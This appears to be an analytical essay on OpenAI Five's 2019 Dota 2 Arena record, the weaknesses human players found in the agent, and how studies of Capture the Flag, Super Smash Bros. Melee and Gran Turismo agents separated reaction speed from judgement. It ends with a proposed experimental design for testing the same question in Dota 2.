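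The first human win came after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event, according to GamesBeat. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that only three teams won in the first 1,000 games. If each of them won only once in that period, people won 0.3 per cent of those games and 0.6 per cent of the rest. Brockman said the Dota community had worked together to catalogue the agent's weaknesses, so players may have been learning from one another. But there were few human wins, and one exceptional team had a large effect on the percentages.

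A team led by a player called ainodehna won ten games in a row, according to Player.One. Its wins make up almost a quarter of the human total. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, and a team with a 1 per cent chance would practically never do it. By then, ainodehna's team was almost certainly better than the agent under these rules, whether through skill or because it had found something that worked repeatedly.

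The average team played only 2.3 games, so it had no comparable chance to learn. The agent's 99 per cent win rate therefore mostly measures its results against people who had barely played against it. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24 per cent of their games. That figure overestimates their chances, because it leaves out equally good teams that happened to lose every game, but it is still far above the 1 per cent that the overall record implies.

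The winners were strong players. GamesBeat counted 115 of them, with an average rating of 6,500, and 63 per cent held the game's highest rank, Immortal. Twenty-nine winning teams of five would have 145 places, so some people must have won with more than one team. This may be why Player.One counts only 22 winning teams.

Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of "easy-to-execute exploits" that work against hand-written bots. The ten-game streak is consistent with this, because a method can be reliable and still be too difficult for most players. But the streak also answers OpenAI's original question by showing that at least one team could beat the agent consistently.

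### Fighting better, or avoiding fights?

It is less clear how ainodehna's team won. WIN.gg writes that teams repeated their most successful patterns of play because the agent stayed the same, but it does not describe them. Player.One gives only statistics. The winners may have exploited the agent's fixed habits or been good enough to beat it in ordinary fights.

The game lengths give a small clue to how the teams won. The shortest game Player.One lists took 26:32, and the longest took an hour and 11 minutes. These figures seem to cover only the 42 human wins, since the agent often won in less than 26:32. If so, no team won by overwhelming the agent early, which fits the pattern of the previous August. A team could have spent that time avoiding the agent and collecting gold, or slowly getting ahead in fights.

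Player.One gives 57 as the most kills by a human team and 68 as the most by the agent. If the second number also comes from a game that people won, that game would look much like the paiN game, in which a human team lost many fights but won by destroying buildings. One game does not show that the other 41 went the same way.

Of the 42 games that human teams won, they played 27 on the Radiant side of the map and 15 on the other side, Dire. The map is not symmetrical, and OpenAI's team reported that Radiant won about 55 per cent of matches between copies of the agent. An advantage of that size could account for most of the difference. But nadipity also mentioned that when the agent played Dire, it put too much effort into destroying the outer tower in its opponents' safe lane. A human team on Radiant that expected this could prepare an ambush there, or let the tower fall and take something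 more valuable elsewhere.

The Reddit session brought out other weaknesses that opponents could use:

- **Wards.** The agent sometimes put four in the same place. One OpenAI developer thought it did this to make room for better items, and FakePsyho believed that its warding had become worse since the Benchmark. Badly placed wards would make it easier to cross the map unseen.
- **Area spells.** One participant said that the agent still walked into Shrapnel, and noticed the ridge made by Fissure only when it blocked a hero's path. A member of OpenAI's team agreed that some observations were missing.
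- **Barracks.** Each lane has one barracks for creeps that fight at close range and one for creeps that shoot. FakePsyho thought that the agent had failed to learn to destroy the close-range one first, though he allowed that people might be wrong about this.
- **Expected events.** When a person and the agent raced for a bounty rune, which appears at a known time, nadipity said that the person almost always won. Anticipation was worth more there than a short reaction time.

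Several participants also thought the agent was vulnerable to split pushing (taking undefended buildings). OpenAI's developers did not confirm this, and FakePsyho told one participant that the agent's strategies were much more varied than five heroes attacking together. Split pushing would be the natural way to beat a team that wins most of its fights, but the Arena's small hero pool and ban on illusions made it harder than in normal Dota.

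## How have other game agents been tested for speed against judgement?

OpenAI did not publish a test of OpenAI Five at different reaction speeds, but researchers have slowed down agents for three other games. A Capture the Flag agent with a 267-millisecond delay lost only about a fifth of its games against strong players. A racing agent with a 250-millisecond delay still set superhuman lap times. But an agent for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee with a delay of about 200 milliseconds lost most of its games against a professional, although an earlier version with a 33-millisecond delay had beaten professionals. Speed matters more in some games than in others, so we cannot infer from these results how much it mattered in Dota 2.

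### Slowing down a trained agent

The basic experiment is to run an agent at several reaction delays and record how often it beats the same people at each. If it wins as often at 500 milliseconds as at 80, its reflexes cannot explain much of its success. They explain a lot of it if its win rate drops sharply once it reacts more slowly than its opponents.

Researchers also have to decide whether to retrain the agent for each setting. Giving an existing agent a longer delay without retraining it measures how much it relied on its speed. The agent will play badly partly because its timing is wrong, so the result is a lower limit on how well a slower agent could play. Retraining with the longer delay tests whether an agent can win without that speed, but the agent may adapt by changing its strategy, for example by avoiding fights.

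DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested agents on Capture the Flag, played in a modified version of the shooter Quake III Arena. Two teams each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base, and players can "tag" opponents to send them back to their starting point. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that each received a low-resolution picture of their own view 15 times a second. They did not get the exact game data that OpenAI Five received, and they had no shared view because teammates could not exchange information outside the game.

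In a tournament with 40 experienced players, a team of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two people. The agents tried to tag an opponent 258 milliseconds after the opponent first appeared, compared with 559 for people. The agents succeeded in 80 per cent of their attempts and people in 48 per cent, although people were better at long range.

The human figure is more than twice the 250 milliseconds that OpenAI used for comparison. Although it includes the time needed to turn and aim, and the players were not professionals, it is good evidence that laboratory figures understate how long people take to respond during a game.

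To test the effect of tagging accuracy, Jaderberg and colleagues discarded some of the agents' successful tags in games against scripted bots, without retraining the agents. Reducing accuracy from 80 to about 40 per cent lowered the agents' chance of winning from 100 to 90 per cent. At human accuracy, the agents still won more often than people did, but their average lead in flags was about the same as people's. Accuracy may therefore have contributed more to their advantage than the win rate suggests.

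The test of speed was weaker. The researchers discarded shots at random, which increased the average time before a tag succeeded. The agents won just as often when that average was 375 milliseconds, and won 85 per cent of the time when it was 448. People averaged 627 milliseconds, so the test never slowed the agents to human speed. It also did not delay the agents in seeing an opponent or turning to face one.

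### Training with a delay

A year later, the team trained agents that saw everything with a true delay of 267 milliseconds (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, *Capture the Flag*, 2019). Strong players won 21 per cent of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12 per cent. People specifically looking for weaknesses won 30 per cent.

This delay was added to the time the agents needed to aim and shoot, so it was fairer than it looks next to the human time of 559 milliseconds. If aiming and shooting still took 258 milliseconds, the agents would have attempted a tag after about 525.

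The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did, but they picked up, captured and recovered more flags. They apparently won by moving around the map better and choosing better moments to go for the flag. This is the clearest published case of a team agent beating people without an obvious advantage in speed.

It is harder to tell how much the delay weakened the agents. In the 2018 tournament, no all-human team beat a pair of agents, so a human win rate of 21 per cent against agents with the delay suggests that it weakened them substantially. But two professional games testers had won 25 per cent of their games on random maps against agents without the delay, not much less than the 30 per cent later recorded with it. The conditions may have differed between the two studies, so neither comparison is exact.

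The result was very different in Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fast, usually two-player fighting game that runs at 60 frames per second. The agent in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reacted in two frames, or 33 milliseconds. Versions with an action delay of two or four frames were still fairly strong, but performance fell sharply at around six to ten frames (100 to 167 milliseconds), which is still shorter than a person's reaction time.

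Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) investigated why in *At Human Speed*. They queued each action the agent chose so that the game carried it out a fixed number of steps later. Longer delays lowered the agent's results against the game's built-in opponent and in five of six Atari games, with mixed results in the sixth.

A delayed agent struggles partly because it does not know what state it will be in when its action takes effect. A Melee character has more than three hundred possible states, such as jumping, rolling or being stunned, and a good move in one may be useless in another. People deal with this by anticipating, as a tennis player does when returning a serve.

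Firoiu and colleagues gave their agent a second network, P, that predicts the next state of the game from the current state and an action. The agent applies it once for each action waiting in the queue:

s₀ = the current state

sᵢ₊₁ = P(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here *aᵢ* is the next action in the queue. With six actions queued, the agent makes six predictions and chooses its new move for *s₆*, the situation it expects when that move takes effect.

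The agents played test matches against Professor Pro, who was ranked first in the UK and 41st in the world. The average delays below include the time between the agents' observations.

| Agent | Average delay | Training | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without prediction | 208 ms | 7 days | 0 | 6 |
| With prediction | 208 ms | 3 days | 3 | 5 |
| With prediction | 242 ms | 10 days | 2 | 5 |

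The agent with prediction did better at the same delay after less than half the training, but the sample is small. If the two agents with a 208-millisecond delay had been equally good, the one with prediction would still have got all three wins about 15 per cent of the time. Training the agents against each other gave stronger evidence, because the one that predicted the whole delay won by a wide margin.

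The Melee results make any test of this kind harder to interpret. A slowed agent may lose because its opponent now reacts first, or because the agent has not learned to predict, a separate skill that people have practised all their lives. To measure the value of speed alone, researchers would have to give the slowed agent a good way to predict what comes next.

Firoiu and colleagues considered 200 milliseconds the shortest plausible reaction time for a person. OpenAI Five's average of 217 milliseconds is just above that, so they would probably have considered its reactions very fast but humanly possible.

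### Slow to react, but still precise

The racing agent GT Sophy shows that an agent can react slowly and still be precise. Sony AI built it for the driving simulation Gran Turismo. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), it chose actions ten times a second, using exact data on its own car, its opponents and about the next six seconds of track.

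In time trials, where each car drives alone, it beat three of the world's best players, each on a different track, by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds a lap. On the track with the smallest gap, its average lap time over 100 laps was about equal to the best single lap in a database of more than 17,700 players.

Researchers trained GT Sophy, Sony AI's Gran Turismo driving agent, with reaction times of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds. According to The Verge Today's article on the agent's Nature paper, all three versions achieved superhuman lap times.

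That result is impressive but not very surprising. Nothing unexpected happens on an empty track, so a driver can decide well in advance when to brake for a corner. Wurman and colleagues note that GT Sophy could not brake harder than a person but could learn more precisely when to brake. A longer reaction delay barely reduces this advantage.

A Dota 2 agent might likewise still time predictable events, such as last hits, well with a delay of half a second. If OpenAI had slowed its agent to human speed and it had kept winning, that would have ruled out quick reactions as the explanation, but not precise execution. Testing precision would also require adding errors to the agent's timing and aim.

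GT Sophy also needed more than precision to beat people in races. In July 2021, the month of the time trials, its team lost to four top drivers by 86 points to 70. It won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) attributes the first defeat partly to poor tactics among several cars at high speed. The agent could already lap faster than the best drivers in July, so better tactics probably explain much of the improvement.

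*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether the agent needed exact data about the other cars. Its agent drove using only camera images and motion sensors, although a second network that judged its actions in training still received the full data. It performed about as well as GT Sophy and generally better than Mikail Hizal, a former Gran Turismo champion. Lee and colleagues attribute the advantage over Hizal to both agents' near-perfect racing lines, which he could not match. On one track, the new agent did better than GT Sophy, probably because the camera showed which way other cars were facing.

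This fits Canaan and colleagues' argument that playing from images would not take away an agent's advantage in precision.

### What counts as human speed?

A limit that matches a human average can still leave an agent with a large advantage. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked players, according to *3-Dimensional convolutional neural networks for predicting StarCraft Ⅱ results*. DeepMind restricted its rate of action and made it view the game through a camera. But a cap on actions per minute does not control when in the minute the agent acts. Firoiu and colleagues write that top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400 actions a minute. An agent with that cap could take 100 actions in 50 quiet seconds and 300 in the next ten, just as two armies meet, a rate of 30 a second that no person could manage usefully. OpenAI Five could not save up actions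 because each hero was limited to one per timestep.

In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a match between Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, and the best human team at League of Legends, a five-a-side game similar to Dota 2. According to *LoL* (Jack J, 2025), Grok would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, with no better than normal human eyesight, and would react and click no faster than a person. Sheep Esports reported that T1, the reigning world champions, accepted the challenge.

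T1's best-known player, Faker, said that the two sides would agree on a limit on reaction speed for their League of Legends match against Grok, so that judgement and positioning would decide the result (NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話：人類的直覺AI是無法完全趕上的*). PC Gamer's *A Grok update was apparently delayed* cites a Business Insider report that xAI had set up a "war room" to teach Grok the game. In April 2026, IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* reported that the match still had no confirmed date.

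Musk's conditions would remove more of an agent's advantages than OpenAI's did, but "no faster than human" could mean the average player or the fastest professional on his best day. The conditions also don't cover accuracy, or whether one system could watch all five players' screens. If it could, the agent would keep much of the coordination advantage OpenAI Five got from sharing information between its heroes.

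On 1 December 2026, Tesla and SpaceX broadcast three hours of an AI called Groktimus playing the action game Diablo IV from screen images, using keyboard and mouse controls (Imperatrice, 2026, *L'IA de Tesla et SpaceX a passé trois heures à jouer*). Most earlier agents of this kind took a screenshot, thought about it and then acted, which is too slow for an action game. 量子位's *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！* (2026) describes Groktimus fighting monsters alongside three human players. This cooperative play is a useful demonstration of real-time control, but it does not test the agent's judgement against people's.

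### What would a good test need in Dota 2?

The most practical method would be to continue training several copies of a finished agent, each with a different delay. OpenAI did something similar when it tested how far ahead rewards should count. If the agent still observed every fourth frame, delaying its actions by 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16 frames would give average reaction times of 83, 217, 350, 483 and 617 milliseconds. This range includes the 559 milliseconds that Jaderberg and colleagues measured in people.

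Each delay should also vary from one event to the next. Otherwise, an agent with an average delay of 217 milliseconds would counter Lion's 300-millisecond stun every time, and one with an average of 350 would almost never counter it. A person who averages 350 milliseconds would sometimes react in time. Firoiu and colleagues expected variable delays to be difficult for an agent that relies on prediction, so the copies would probably need a lot of extra training.

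Wurman and colleagues found that racing only against copies of itself left GT Sophy unprepared for people, who might brake a fraction of a second earlier than it would. They then varied its training opponents by adding slower and older agents.

Changing the delay would test only reactions. Separate versions of the agent could test other advantages:

| Change to the agent | What a fall in its win rate would suggest |
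|---|---|
| Longer delay that varies | It relied on quick reactions |
| Random errors in timing and targets | It relied on precise execution |
| One screen of the map at a time for each hero | It relied on seeing everything at once |
| Heroes controlled by separately trained networks | It relied on five copies that judge alike |

OpenAI had two separately trained agents, OpenAI Five and Rerun, so it could have tried the last of these by putting them on the same team. They would probably have performed somewhat worse just because they had never played together. Jaderberg and colleagues reduced this problem by training 30 agents together with changing teammates.

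The games should use the full rules, including all the heroes and illusions. Otherwise the human teams would have to learn a restricted game during the experiment, and they might improve for reasons unrelated to the agent's delay. If training with every hero cost too much, mirror matches would at least remove the effect of the draft.

Opponents would also need time to practise. In the 2018 Capture the Flag study, two professional testers played repeatedly on a fixed map. After six hours they could beat the agents consistently, by learning the agents' usual routes and coordinating to avoid them. When the map changed every game, they won only a quarter of the time. Dota 2 always uses the same map, so a team that studied the agent might have similar success. To keep this learning from distorting the results, each team should play the versions of the agent in random order, without knowing which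 one it is facing.

By the usual statistical standards, such a test would need about 390 games at each setting to distinguish reliably between win rates of 50 and 60 per cent. A single professional team could not play that many, but the public played 4,117 games, excluding abandoned ones, during the four-day Arena in April 2019. If OpenAI had prepared five versions with different delays and assigned them at random, each would have played more than 800 of those games. That would have been enough to detect a fall in the agent's win rate from 99 to 97 per cent.
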